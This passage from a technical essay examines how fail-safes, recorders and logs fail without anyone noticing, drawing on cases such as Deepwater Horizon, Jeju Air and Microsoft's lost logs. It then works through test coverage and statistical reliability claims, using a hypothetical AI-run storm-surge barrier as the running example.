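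The crew tested the blades regularly, using a low-pressure command. The deadman used a separate high-pressure command that went through the miswired valve, and no US rule required anyone to test the deadman. A 2003 study for the US offshore regulator had warned that if a deadman's sensors, batteries or electronics failed, "the only (and first) indication of unavailability is failure to operate when needed".

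Even the investigators' early tests were misleading. On land, the yellow pod completed the deadman sequence in all three attempts, although the blades closed late in the first. The engineers had also checked the batteries without a realistic load, and batteries of this type show a normal voltage until they supply current. A later test under a realistic load revealed the failure.

A routine test can also hide a fault for years. At BP's Texas City refinery, technicians checked a drum's high-level alarm every six months by pushing its float up with a metal rod. This showed that the alarm would sound if the float rose, but not that liquid in the drum would raise the float. According to the CSB, the method concealed a defect in the float that probably kept the alarm silent before the 2005 explosion.

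### How often emergency generators fail

To calculate how often fail-safes fail, someone has to count the times they worked when called on as well as the times they failed, so a single accident is not enough. The US nuclear industry keeps this count for the emergency diesel generators that power a plant's safety equipment when the grid goes down.

By the late 1970s, generators at operating plants started on demand about 94% of the time on average, compared with a goal of 99% for new plants, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item B-56*.

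Suppose the hypothetical protection channel relied on one such generator and the grid failed during every high water. The generator alone would give the channel a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 6 in 100, sixty times the target. Over 40 high waters, the chance of at least one failed start would be about 92%.

Plants' emergency generators have become more reliable in recent years. Idaho National Laboratory's *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, which covers 1998 to 2022, found that from 2013 to 2022 they became less likely to fail when starting or taking up load, and were out of service less often. The 2019 edition, with data up to 2018, found that failures after the first hour of running had also become less frequent.

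The studies separate failures to start from failures to keep running because a generator that starts promptly may still stop an hour later. The hypothetical barrier needs power for half a day in a surge. A monthly test that runs the engine for five minutes would miss a cooling fault that takes an hour to stop it.

Pooling data from many plants reveals a high failure rate sooner. A plant that tested one generator monthly at the old 94% success rate would see a failed start about every 17 months, and its staff might blame each one on bad luck. Across a hundred such plants, the same rate would produce about six failures a month. All US nuclear plants send reliability data to a shared database, and the laboratory is allowed to publish industry averages but not reports that identify a plant. This probably makes owners more willing to report failures honestly. Flood barriers would be harder to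 study this way, because the Netherlands has only six storm surge barriers and each is rarely needed.

### Fail-safes that people weakened

People can defeat a fail-safe without breaking anything. For most of the drilling at Macondo, the rig used 6⅝-inch drillpipe, which the preventer's blades could not reliably cut. Emails show that at least one senior supervisor knew this. Transocean's workaround was to cut the pipe with a stronger ram and then close the blades over the empty hole. A person on the rig could order this sequence, but the deadman could not carry it out.

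The automatic fail-safe could therefore have failed while the larger pipe was in place, even if all its wiring and batteries worked. The CSB found no record that BP or Transocean had assessed this risk. The blades had cut such a pipe once, in 2003, but one success did not show that they could do so reliably. On the day of the accident, the preventer held a narrower 5½-inch pipe, so the mismatch did not cause the disaster.

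Another safeguard did make matters worse because of how it was set. As the crew tried to close the well, they activated a diverter to carry the escaping fluids away from the rig floor. The diverter could send the fluids overboard or into a separator that removes gas from drilling mud. It was preset to the separator, the normal arrangement, to avoid spilling oil-based mud into the sea. The flow overwhelmed the separator within moments, and oil and gas blew out onto the rig.

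Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified in July 2010 that the general alarm was set not to sound automatically because managers did not want false alarms to wake people at night. Transocean said the setting avoided needless general alarms and that the bridge crew still monitored the individual detectors. The crew could sound the general alarm by hand, but someone had to recognise the danger and act in time.

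A proof test would probably have missed all three problems, because the equipment was doing what people had set it up to do. An owner is more likely to find such problems by writing down the limits of each fail-safe and checking them whenever equipment or settings change. At the hypothetical barrier, one limit might be the most current that the protection channel's batteries can supply to the motors. If the agency fitted stronger motors in year 12, someone would have to check whether the batteries could still drive them.

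### Recorders that lost power or erased the evidence

An emergency can stop the recorder that is meant to capture it. On 29 December 2024, Jeju Air flight 2216 struck birds near Muan airport in South Korea, landed without its wheels down and hit an embankment. Of the 181 people on board, 179 died. The aircraft's cockpit voice recorder and flight data recorder had both stopped about four minutes before the crash (ABC News' *Black boxes from South Korea plane crash failed to record*).

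The two recorders on the Jeju Air plane that crashed in South Korea needed power from the aircraft and stopped five seconds after the left engine was shut down, The Spokesman-Review reported. The shutdown had disabled the generator that supplied them, according to Gulf News' *South Korea’s deadly Jeju Air crash*. Having two recorders did not help, because the same loss of power stopped both.

The missing minutes matter to a dispute about the pilots. According to an investigators' update reported in Reuters' *Jeju Air jet still had a working engine when it crashed* (2025), the pilots shut down one engine while the other, though damaged, still worked and could have kept the aircraft flying. Victims' families and the pilots' union objected that the investigators were blaming the pilots too early. The missing recordings make it harder to establish why the crew did not lower the wheels by hand,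 or whether the backup generator was running. Investigators had not published a final report by late July 2025.

Engineers could have found this weakness on the ground by switching off each power source in turn and checking whether both recorders kept running. Some newer recorders have their own battery so they can keep running until the end of the flight, and the hypothetical barrier's recorder needs one too.

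A recorder can lose evidence even when it works as designed. For years, US rules only required cockpit voice recorders to keep the last two hours of sound, and new sound replaced anything older. A serious crash usually cuts the power, which preserves the recording, but after a near miss the aircraft still has power and the recorder keeps erasing old sound until somebody switches it off.

*Extended Duration Cockpit Voice Recorders* (2018), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), lists 34 losses of cockpit voice recordings between April 2002 and June 2018 in two tables. One table has two losses from 2002 and 15 since 2003, although the text gives the number since 2003 as 14. The other has 17 losses in which the flight continued for more than two hours after the event.

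By January 2024 the NTSB had counted at least 14 more lost recordings since its 2018 recommendations, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026). The NTSB reported that they included recordings from seven serious runway incursions in 2023. These figures exclude investigations in which the recording survived, so they are not failure rates.

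One of the lost recordings came from Northwest Airlines flight 188, whose pilots flew past their destination in October 2009 and were out of radio contact for about 77 minutes. They blamed distractions in the cockpit. The recorder kept only the last 30 minutes of sound, so the rest of the flight overwrote the relevant part, and the NTSB could not establish what the distraction had been.

The call for longer recordings came from a near miss in San Francisco in July 2017. An Air Canada jet lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting, and descended to about 100 feet before climbing away. The airline's officials learned how serious this was only after the recorder had overwritten the audio. The delay before notification was 46 hours (see table). The NTSB recommended recorders that keep 25 hours. Even 25 hours might have been too short here if the aircraft had been powered for most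 of the delay.

Telling crews to save the recording had not been enough. In 2002 the NTSB recommended that crews switch off the recorder after any reportable event, and the Federal Aviation Administration then advised airlines to add this to their checklists. Most of the losses in the two tables happened after that. People often did not realise that an event was serious until it was too late to save the recording.

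A 2024 law requires 25-hour recorders in US airliners built after 16 May 2025 and gives operators until May 2030 to install them in existing airliners. In February 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration extended the requirement to other new aircraft, with later deadlines. The agency estimated the extra price of a 25-hour unit at no more than about $5,200.

Investigators could have predicted many of the losses by comparing how long a recorder keeps sound with how long people take to report a problem. The hypothetical agency should check past complaints and maintenance reports for such delays before it decides to overwrite ordinary video after 30 days.

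### Missing entries in Microsoft's security logs

Software bugs can also cause records to be lost, and an owner cannot predict these losses as they can with overwriting, which follows a known rule. In September 2024, Microsoft lost part of the security logs that its cloud customers use to detect break-ins, although the services themselves kept running. Engineers had fixed a bug in the system that collects logs, and the fix triggered another bug in some of the programs that upload them. Entries began going missing at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September, according to Microsoft's review, quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*.

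Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September but took another two weeks to introduce a temporary workaround. The customer notice seen by Business Insider dated the fault from 2 to 19 September. CISO2CISO, citing the later review, reported that problems continued for some services until as late as 3 October. The affected products included Entra, which handles sign-ins, and Sentinel, which customers use to look for attacks. Microsoft said the failure was unrelated to any security compromise, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

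The loss was harder for customers to notice because it was only partial, and someone who opened an affected log could still have seen new entries arriving. An administrator who found no suspicious sign-ins in the log could not tell whether there had been none or their entries were missing. A Merkle tree would not have solved this, because it protects only the entries that are added to it. DigiCert's Yeti error, by contrast, came to light because the damaged entry was there to check.

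Numbering each record at its source would reveal many gaps. If record 1,204 arrives and the next is 1,207, two are missing. The owner can also send a harmless test entry every hour and raise an alarm if it does not appear in the log. If a fault removed 5% of entries at random, hourly test entries would have a 71% chance of revealing it within a day and 97% within three days. They would be less likely to reveal a fault that affected only certain kinds of entry, so the tests should imitate all the important kinds.

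Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building AI agents, did not log some administrative actions that Microsoft had documented as logged. Calculating a failure rate for such a log would require a count of all the actions that should have produced an entry, and calculating a PFD for shutting down an AI would require a count of every attempt, including the successful ones. None of the incidents described here provides either count for an AI in service, so the hypothetical agency could not use them to estimate how often its AI's log or shutdown would fail.

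### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

A complete record is of little use to someone who cannot get it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver assistance, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

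In August 2025 a jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Carrier Management (2026) reported that Tesla was expected to appeal.

Before the trial, the plaintiffs asked Tesla for key data about the fatal crash, and the company said it did not have the data, Thadani and Siddiqui reported in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. The plaintiffs then had a hacker known as greentheonly examine a copy of the memory from the car's Autopilot unit. Within minutes, the hacker found the data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received it, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025). Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers. The plaintiffs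 argued that the company had hidden the data because it knew it was at fault.

Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla called its failure to offer the evidence earlier an unintentional mistake. In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) denied any cover-up. It argued that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that nobody had deleted or corrupted the relevant data, and that those experts had obtained a great deal of valuable information from it. Tesla also objected that the accusation had inflamed the jury and had no bearing on whether the car was defective. By Tesla's account, the judge ruled the matter irrelevant to punitive damages but let the plaintiffs use it in their closing argument.

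The jury did not decide whether Tesla hid the data, because the claims before it concerned the car's design and Tesla's warnings. But by Tesla's own account, the data existed and the company failed to offer them when it should have. The plaintiffs found the data because the car's memory had survived the crash and they had access to it.

The search might have been shorter if the car's owner had automatically received a list of the files Tesla had accepted, because the lawyers could then have asked for each one by name. The hypothetical agency can keep such a list by logging the hash of every file it sends to its supplier. It could also request one old file at random each year, so that both sides would discover any retrieval problem before an accident gave them a reason to argue about it.

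### How long the failures stayed hidden

| Failure type | Case | How long it stayed hidden | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant faults | Deepwater Horizon control pods | From before the preventer reached the Macondo well until after the accident | Tests of the recovered pods |
| Failure to start or run | US emergency diesel generators | Until the next test or demand | Failed starts and runs, with rates from pooled data |
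| Weakened by people | Deepwater Horizon drillpipe | Known to at least one supervisor, but not in any risk assessment the CSB found | Emails and the maker's cutting limits |
| Recorder without power | Jeju Air 2216 | Until after the crash | Analysis of both recorders |
| Recording overwritten | At least 48 US investigations, 2002 to 2024 | Often hours or days | Investigators' attempts to obtain the sound |
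| Log partly missing | Microsoft, 2024 | Up to three days for Microsoft, longer for customers | Microsoft's detection, then its notices |
| Record not produced | Benavides v. Tesla | Years | A copy in the car's memory |

Apart from the generators, these cases are a biased sample, because most became known when something went badly wrong and prompted an investigation. Engineers raised the Deepwater Horizon's preventer from the seabed and examined it for months, but few owners would take apart a preventer that had never faced an emergency. Other pods may have had undetected pairs of faults that cancelled each other out.

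Relying on famous accidents can make fail-safes look worse than they are, because a blowout preventer that seals a well rarely makes the news. It can also hide common faults in fail-safes that have not yet been needed. If 1,000 hypothetical plants had the same dormant fault in their fail-safes, and each needed its fail-safe once in 20 years on average, about 50 would fail in the first year and the other 950 would still appear safe. Famous accidents can help an owner decide what to check, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often a fail-safe will fail.

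## Testing a fail-safe and working out what the tests prove

Finding dormant failures before an emergency requires testing the fail-safe. The results also give some evidence of how often it would fail, but a test can't reveal faults it doesn't exercise, and even a long run of passes supports only a fairly modest claim about its reliability.

### What different tests reveal

A *partial test* exercises one stretch of the path from the water gauge to the gates. Each month, staff at the hypothetical barrier might feed a false high reading into the protection channel's computer, check that it orders the gates to close, and move each gate one metre. This would barely delay shipping and would reveal a dead motor or a crashed program. It would miss a gate that jams halfway, or a battery that runs down before the gates have closed. The metal rod test at the Texas City refinery was also partial, and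 it skipped the step that had failed.

An *end-to-end test* covers the whole path. Staff could hold a plate under the channel's radar gauge so that it measures a high sea, disconnect the mains, and let the channel close and reopen the gates without help. This checks the connections between parts, which partial tests tend to leave out. But a closure on a calm day does not load the hinges as a storm would. The test may also pass when one of two components that can do the same job is broken, as it could have on the Deepwater Horizon, so staff need to repeat the test with each of the two switched off in turn.

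*Fault injection* means causing a fault on purpose and watching how the system reacts. Staff might freeze the AI's computer, unplug a gauge, supply readings that are an hour old or set a clock forward. Setting the clock forward matters for long-lived equipment because some computers store the time as a 32-bit count of seconds since 1970, which overflows on 19 January 2038. If the hypothetical channel had this fault and entered service in January 2030, it could pass eight years of monthly tests and then fail. An engineer could find the fault in an afternoon by moving the clock forward on a spare copy of the computer.

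Drills test the staff. If they have to reach the barrier at night, with the main road closed, and shut the gates by hand, they may find that a password has expired, a key is missing, or only one colleague knows the procedure. A drill announced weeks ahead shows how the team performs when it has had time to prepare, so some drills should be unannounced.

### When testing does harm

Tests wear equipment out. A fast cold start wears a diesel engine more than an hour of steady running does, and each full closure of a gate wears its hinges.

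Staff may also forget to put the fail-safe back into service after a test. When the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant began in 1979, two valves on the emergency water supply were shut, most likely since a test two days earlier. Operators noticed the shut valves about eight minutes into the emergency.

If the hypothetical staff leave the channel bypassed after one test in 1,000, and nobody notices until the next test, the channel is out of action 0.1% of the time. That alone uses up the whole PFD target of 1 in 1,000. Changing how often they test would not help, because monthly tests create twelve times as many chances to forget as yearly ones, but each mistake lasts a twelfth as long. Having a second person check the channel after each test would help, as would an alarm that sounds for as long as a bypass is in place.

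The test itself also takes the channel out of service. If each test lasts *d* hours and the interval between tests is *T*, the PFD is about

λ × *T* ÷ 2 + *d* ÷ *T*

where λ is the rate of dangerous hidden faults. The first part shrinks with more frequent testing and the second grows. With one fault per million hours and four-hour tests, the best interval is about four months, and the PFD cannot fall below 2.8 in 1,000. A barrier's owner can largely avoid this problem by testing only when the forecast is calm. An owner whose emergencies come without warning, as they do at a chemical plant, cannot.

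### The PFD when tests miss some faults

The earlier PFD of 4.4 in 1,000 for one channel assumed that each yearly test finds every hidden fault. With test coverage *C*, staff find and repair a share *C* of the faults at each test. The rest accumulate until an overhaul, or until the end of the equipment's life, *L*. The average PFD is then about

*C* × λ × *T* ÷ 2 + (1 − *C*) × λ × *L* ÷ 2

For the hypothetical channel, with coverage of 90%, yearly tests and no overhaul for 40 years (350,400 hours), this gives

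0.9 × 0.00438 + 0.1 × 0.1752 ≈ 0.0039 + 0.0175 = 0.0215

The PFD is about 2.1 in 100, almost five times the earlier figure. The 10% of faults that the test misses account for more than four fifths of it.

| Tests of one hypothetical channel over 40 years | Average PFD per 10,000 demands |
|---|---|
| Yearly, finding every fault | 44 |
| Yearly, finding 90% | 215 |
| Monthly, finding 90% | 178 |
| Yearly, finding 99% | 61 |
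| Yearly, finding 90%, with a complete test every ten years | 83 |
| Monthly, finding 90%, with a complete test every year | 7.7 |

Testing more often helps little if every test misses the same faults. Only the last arrangement meets the target of 10 per 10,000. It resembles the routine at the Maeslant and Hartel barriers, but it reaches 7.7 per 10,000 only if the yearly test finds every fault.

An average of 2.1 in 100 can also mislead. The hypothetical channel has only about a 3% chance of ever developing a fault its tests cannot find. If it does, it stays broken for the rest of the 40 years, because the AI normally closes the gates and nobody sees that the channel could not have closed them. The agency could therefore let the channel carry out one real closure each year, with the AI and the staff ready to step in.

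Coverage is hard to know because a list of possible faults contains only those somebody has thought of. Engineers can estimate it by planting faults in a spare channel. If they plant 50 and the test finds 45, the estimate is 90%, but with a sample this small, the true coverage could plausibly be from about 78% to 97%. The hypothetical PFD could then be from about 1 in 100 to 4 in 100, even if the planted faults resemble the real ones.

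These figures also assume that the channel is as likely to develop a fault in its fortieth year as in its first. In practice, seals harden and insulation cracks. If the hypothetical fault rate rose steadily to three times its starting value, the average PFD would be about 3.7 in 100 instead of 2.1. In the last year it would be about 8 in 100, compared with 4 in 100 without ageing. A clean record from the first twenty years would not show this, since it would come from younger equipment. Replacing worn parts on a schedule keeps the rate down, but parts can be installed wrongly, so each replacement needs its own end-to-end test.

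### How many tests a claim needs

The calculations so far start from an assumed fault rate. An owner can also start from test results and work out what PFD they support.

A channel that fails one demand in 1,000 passes a single test with probability 0.999, and *n* tests in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ. The owner wants a run so long that a channel this bad would get through it at most 5% of the time:

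0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

Showing a PFD below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence therefore takes 2,995 tests without a failure, or 250 years of monthly tests. Forty years of monthly tests without a failure, 480 in all, would show only that the PFD is below about 6 in 1,000. The 40 yearly high waters alone would show only that it is below about 7 in 100.

Peter Ladkin, a specialist in software safety, gives a rule of thumb in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (2015). Showing that a failure probability is below 1 in 10ˣ takes about 3 × 10ˣ demands without failure for 95% confidence, and 4.6 × 10ˣ for 99%. A table in IEC 61508 gives similar figures, requiring 30,000 demands for safety integrity level 3 at 95% confidence. That would take 2,500 years at one test a month.

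The 95% means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of showing no failures, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean that the PFD has a 95% chance of being below 1 in 1,000. Good equipment can also fail the test. A hypothetical channel with a PFD of 1 in 2,000, twice as good as required, would have a 78% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 tests.

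Simulation makes it more practical to test 2,995 storms. If a copy of the channel's computer can run through each one in a minute, the whole set takes about 50 hours. But this tests only the computer and its program. The motors, hinges and gates still have to move in real time, and they would wear out long before the 2,995th closure.

### What has to be true for the sum to count

The tests must resemble real demands. Ladkin requires the mix of inputs in the past record to be identical to the mix in future use. In Ladkin's example of how a small difference can matter, a particular combination of inputs switches software into a maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the past record but occasionally occurs in the new installation, the software will fail there, no matter how good its record is.

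People may not know what the software depends on. In another of Ladkin's examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not use satellite navigation signals in any way. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

The tests must also be independent of each other. Running the same simulated storm 2,995 times would show little more than running it once, because the program would do the same thing each time. Results can also depend on each other if the software carries state over from one demand to the next. Ladkin finds it close to infeasible to justify an operating system by about 100 million failure-free hours, as one proposal suggests, because the system's behaviour depends on everything that has happened since it started. A protection function that returns to the same initial state after every demand often meets the independence requirement.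 The hypothetical channel should therefore reset itself after each closure, and its engineers should prove that it does.

Someone must notice every failure, including one that another fault hides. The tests must also exercise the channel in the state it would be in when a real storm arrives. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* points out that a program may already have frozen unnoticed when a demand arrives. A test bench that restarts the program before each simulated storm would never reveal this.

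Finally, the system must stay the same. If the hypothetical agency replaces its control computers every 15 years, each generation gets only 180 monthly tests, which support a PFD of about 1.7 in 100. The count starts again with each replacement.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Aircraft makers face a much stricter target of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this target is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

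Showing that software meets the target is difficult. Without other evidence, a failure-free run gives only a 50% chance that the software will run for that long again without failing. Establishing a 50% chance of lasting 10⁹ hours would therefore take 10⁹ hours of failure-free running, or about 114,000 years.

Repairing faults as tests reveal them gives diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a military-style command and control system whose engineers fixed it after each failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

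A good development method does not provide enough evidence either. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and the assessor has no other evidence about it, the estimated chance that the next one succeeds is 11 in 12. That is encouraging, but the remaining 1 in 12 chance of failure is far above 10⁻⁹.

Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long testing would take. For a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour flight, waiting for a single failure would take 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

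The two NASA researchers also consider whether several separately written programs could together reach the target. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no such failure. The engineers would conclude that the programs were independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of 1,000.

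Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a slow system that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected testing time for the same target falls to 1.3 years. They warn that slow systems usually need longer for each input, and that somebody has to check every answer.

The hypothetical protection channel fits this exception well, with one demand a year and a far looser target. The AI does not, because it makes a decision every minute, or 525,600 a year. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a disastrous decision in any one year is below 1 in 1,000, the agency would need about 1.6 billion simulated decisions with no disastrous decision among them. At ten seconds each, these would take one computer 500 years. A thousand computers could finish in six months, but the agency would also have to show that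 the simulated storms were a fair sample of real ones, including storms nobody has yet seen.

Eighteen years after their first paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that fast computers had made very long simulated tests practical. What such tests can show is then limited mainly by doubts about the test equipment and the program that decides whether each answer is right. The limit depends on the system and the evidence, and they had not fixed it at 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, as readers often thought. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. A reactor design proposed for Britain called for a protection system with a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁹, compared with 10⁻⁷ for the one at Sizewell B.

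### The dispute over statistics for software

Some engineers reject failure probabilities for software altogether. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that the usual calculation treats each run of a program like a toss of the same coin, although the odds can change from one run to the next. One of their examples is a program that works perfectly for 65,535 runs and fails on the next because a counter overflows. Another is a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure, then failed on 29 February 2020.

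Daniels and Tudor also object to adding up the running hours of many copies. A million copies that each run for one hour add up to a million hours of operation, but they don't show that the program can run for two hours.

In their reply, Littlewood and Strigini call the leap-day case a textbook mistake. If a program's behaviour depends on the date, the assessor needs a proper sample of the dates on which people will use it. Such mistakes would be a concern if they were common, but not a reason to give up statistical evidence. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, likewise answers that the examples break the conditions any such calculation must meet.

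Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) argue in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* that deterministic software can still fail unpredictably. The program may always fail on the same input, but nobody knows when that input will arrive. This answers a related objection, that software failures cannot be random because software is deterministic. At the hypothetical barrier, the randomness comes from storms, even if the software contains none.

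The defenders are right about the mathematics, but an assessor can sample the right dates only after realising that dates matter. The jammer case shows that even a developer can easily miss a dependence. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a claim that rests only on a long service record, and to use fault injection to look for hidden dependences.

The two sides disagree less about simple protection channels than their papers' titles suggest. Daniels and Tudor accept that the calculation may be justified for a software interlock that keeps no memory of earlier runs, and Ladkin defends it for protection functions that reset. According to *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, assessors have used such statistics successfully on the protection software of British nuclear plants. An AI that remembers past storms, or that its supplier keeps retraining, would meet neither side's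 conditions.

### Adding what engineers already believe

Tests are rarely the only evidence. Engineers may also know that the design is simple, that reviewers have checked it and that similar channels have worked well. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results. Before the tests, the assessor describes how likely each possible PFD is in a distribution called a *prior*, and afterwards updates it with the results.

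When tests produce few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete one. *Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only a partial belief. The assessor states what the evidence supports, finds the least favourable prior that agrees with it, and reports the result. For the hypothetical channel it could work like this:

1. Before any tests, the assessor is 90% sure that the PFD is at most 1 in 10,000.
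2. The least favourable prior puts this 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000. A much worse channel would soon have failed a test, so a barely unacceptable one is the hardest to rule out.
3. After *n* tests without failure, the assessor compares 0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ for the good channel with 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ for the bad one.
4. The good channel's share of the total first reaches 95% after 830 tests.

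With an initial confidence of 75%, it would take 2,050 tests. Good evidence from the design can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but 830 monthly tests would still take 69 years.

A prior that looks neutral can greatly reduce the testing needed to support a reliability claim. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider the claim that a system has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands, slightly more than the hypothetical barrier would face in its lifetime. If the assessor starts by treating every PFD from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough to support the claim. If the assessor commits only to parts of that prior and assumes the worst about the rest, between about 39,000 and 47,000 are needed.

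Passing more tests can reduce confidence in software. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for the assessor's doubt that the tests are independent. As passes accumulate, it becomes more plausible that the tests are too easy or that the equipment checking the answers misses failures. In their worst-case calculations, confidence first rises with the number of passes and then falls.

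Confidence does not fall in this way if the assessor has good reason to think the system may contain no faults, but it may still never reach the goal. Under their formula, an assessor who is 70% sure that the hypothetical channel is free of faults, and sees a 5% chance that the test results tend to repeat each other, can never become more than about 93% sure that the channel meets its target. To reach 95%, the agency would have to improve the tests rather than run more of the same ones.

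### Extending confidence step by step

A new aircraft type may make about a thousand test flights before it enters service, and its fleet may later make hundreds of millions of flights. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) explains how regulators might reasonably approve the aircraft despite so little testing. The argument starts from the probability that the software has no dangerous faults. If that probability is 90%, there is at least a 90% chance that the software never fails dangerously, however long the fleet flies.

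The remaining 10% needs other evidence. At first, a few aircraft fly for perhaps six months, and the test flights only have to support confidence in that period. If nothing fails, those six months of flying become evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

The mathematics supports fairly long steps. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the hypothetical channel has no dangerous faults, and the channel then handles a large number of demands without failure. Even under the least favourable assumption about the other 10%, the chance that it handles the same number of further demands without failure is about 97%, and the chance that it handles ten times as many further demands is about 93%.

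A single barrier accumulates operating experience much more slowly than a fleet. The hypothetical agency could let the AI advise the staff for the first few winters, then let it close the gates while they watch, and only later let it work unsupervised. The town would bear the risk at each step, and the agency would have only a handful of real storms to judge by. Most of its confidence would therefore have to come from its initial belief, which Bloomfield and Rushby doubt anyone can justify for an AI.

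### How much evidence survives a software change

Daniels and Tudor hold that any change to the software restarts the count, unless someone can justify still using the earlier data. Taken literally, this rule would leave a frequently updated system with almost no evidence. In Zhao and colleagues' less drastic method, the assessor treats the failure rates before and after the change as two unknowns and states how confident they are, given the evidence, that the two are linked.

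Suppose the hypothetical assessor was 95% sure that the old version met its target and is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The chance that either judgment is wrong is at most 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% sure that the new version meets the target. If the assessor were only 60% sure that the new version is no worse, that minimum would drop to 55%. For a one-line correction to a simple program, 90% may well be too cautious. Retraining an AI can change its response to every input, so even 60% might be hard to justify.

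The hypothetical agency can therefore protect its evidence by leaving the protection channel unchanged when it updates the AI. But Zhao and colleagues note that changing the AI changes which failures the safety system has to handle. If the old AI's typical mistake was to close the gates late, the channel's record comes from closing open gates. If the new AI sometimes stops the gates halfway, the channel would have to handle partly closed gates, which it has never done.

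### Records that do not give the type of failure

A log may record that a failure occurred but not its type. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They use conservative Bayesian inference to compare assessors who know only that a failure occurred with assessors who also know its type.

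While there are no failures, the missing detail makes no difference. All the assessors need the same number of successes to reach 95% confidence.

In one case that Salako and Muhammad calculate, the monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who knows the type of error needs about 10¹³ further successes to regain 95% confidence, around 1,000 times as many as an assessor whose coarse record doesn't show the type thinks necessary. If the evidence leaves open the possibility that a good monitor would never make one of the two types of error, no number of further successes is enough.

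A smaller, hypothetical example shows why. A good protection channel fails one test in 10,000, almost always by closing the gates needlessly, and fails to close them in only one test in 10 million. A bad channel fails one test in 100, with failures split evenly between the two types. If the log records one failure of unknown type, that result is 100 times as likely with the bad channel as with the good one. If the log records that the gates failed to close, the result is 50,000 times as likely. It would take about 460 further passes to offset the first result and almost 1,100 to offset the second. If the gates failed to close but the log didn't record the type of failure, an assessor would regain confidence too soon.

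Salako and Muhammad give a conservative rule for old records that lack each failure's type. The assessor calculates the confidence for every possible way of dividing the failures between the types and reports the lowest. This avoids overstating confidence, but the result may be too low to be useful, so it is much better to record each failure's type when it happens.

Identifying the type can take work. If the hypothetical channel closes the gates and the town stays dry, that outcome alone does not show whether the closure was necessary. Someone has to use the recorded water levels to work out what would have happened with the gates open. Salako and Muhammad's figures come from illustrative targets, not from a real fleet, and apply only between significant software updates. The exact factor of 1,000 matters less than the fact that the error leads to too much trust.

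### What formal proof can settle

A *formal proof* shows by logic that a program, or a model of it, has a stated property for every possible input, whereas tests can only check a sample of them.

The hypothetical protection channel is simple enough to test in every possible case. If it rounds the sea and river levels to the nearest centimetre over a range of ten metres, there are about a million pairs of readings. Three on-off conditions, such as whether the mains supply is working, raise the total to about eight million cases, which a computer could check in seconds. Engineers could then be sure that the program's logic never opens the gates while the sea is higher than the river, and always orders a closure at the set level. Timers and memory multiply the cases, which is another reason to keep the channel simple.

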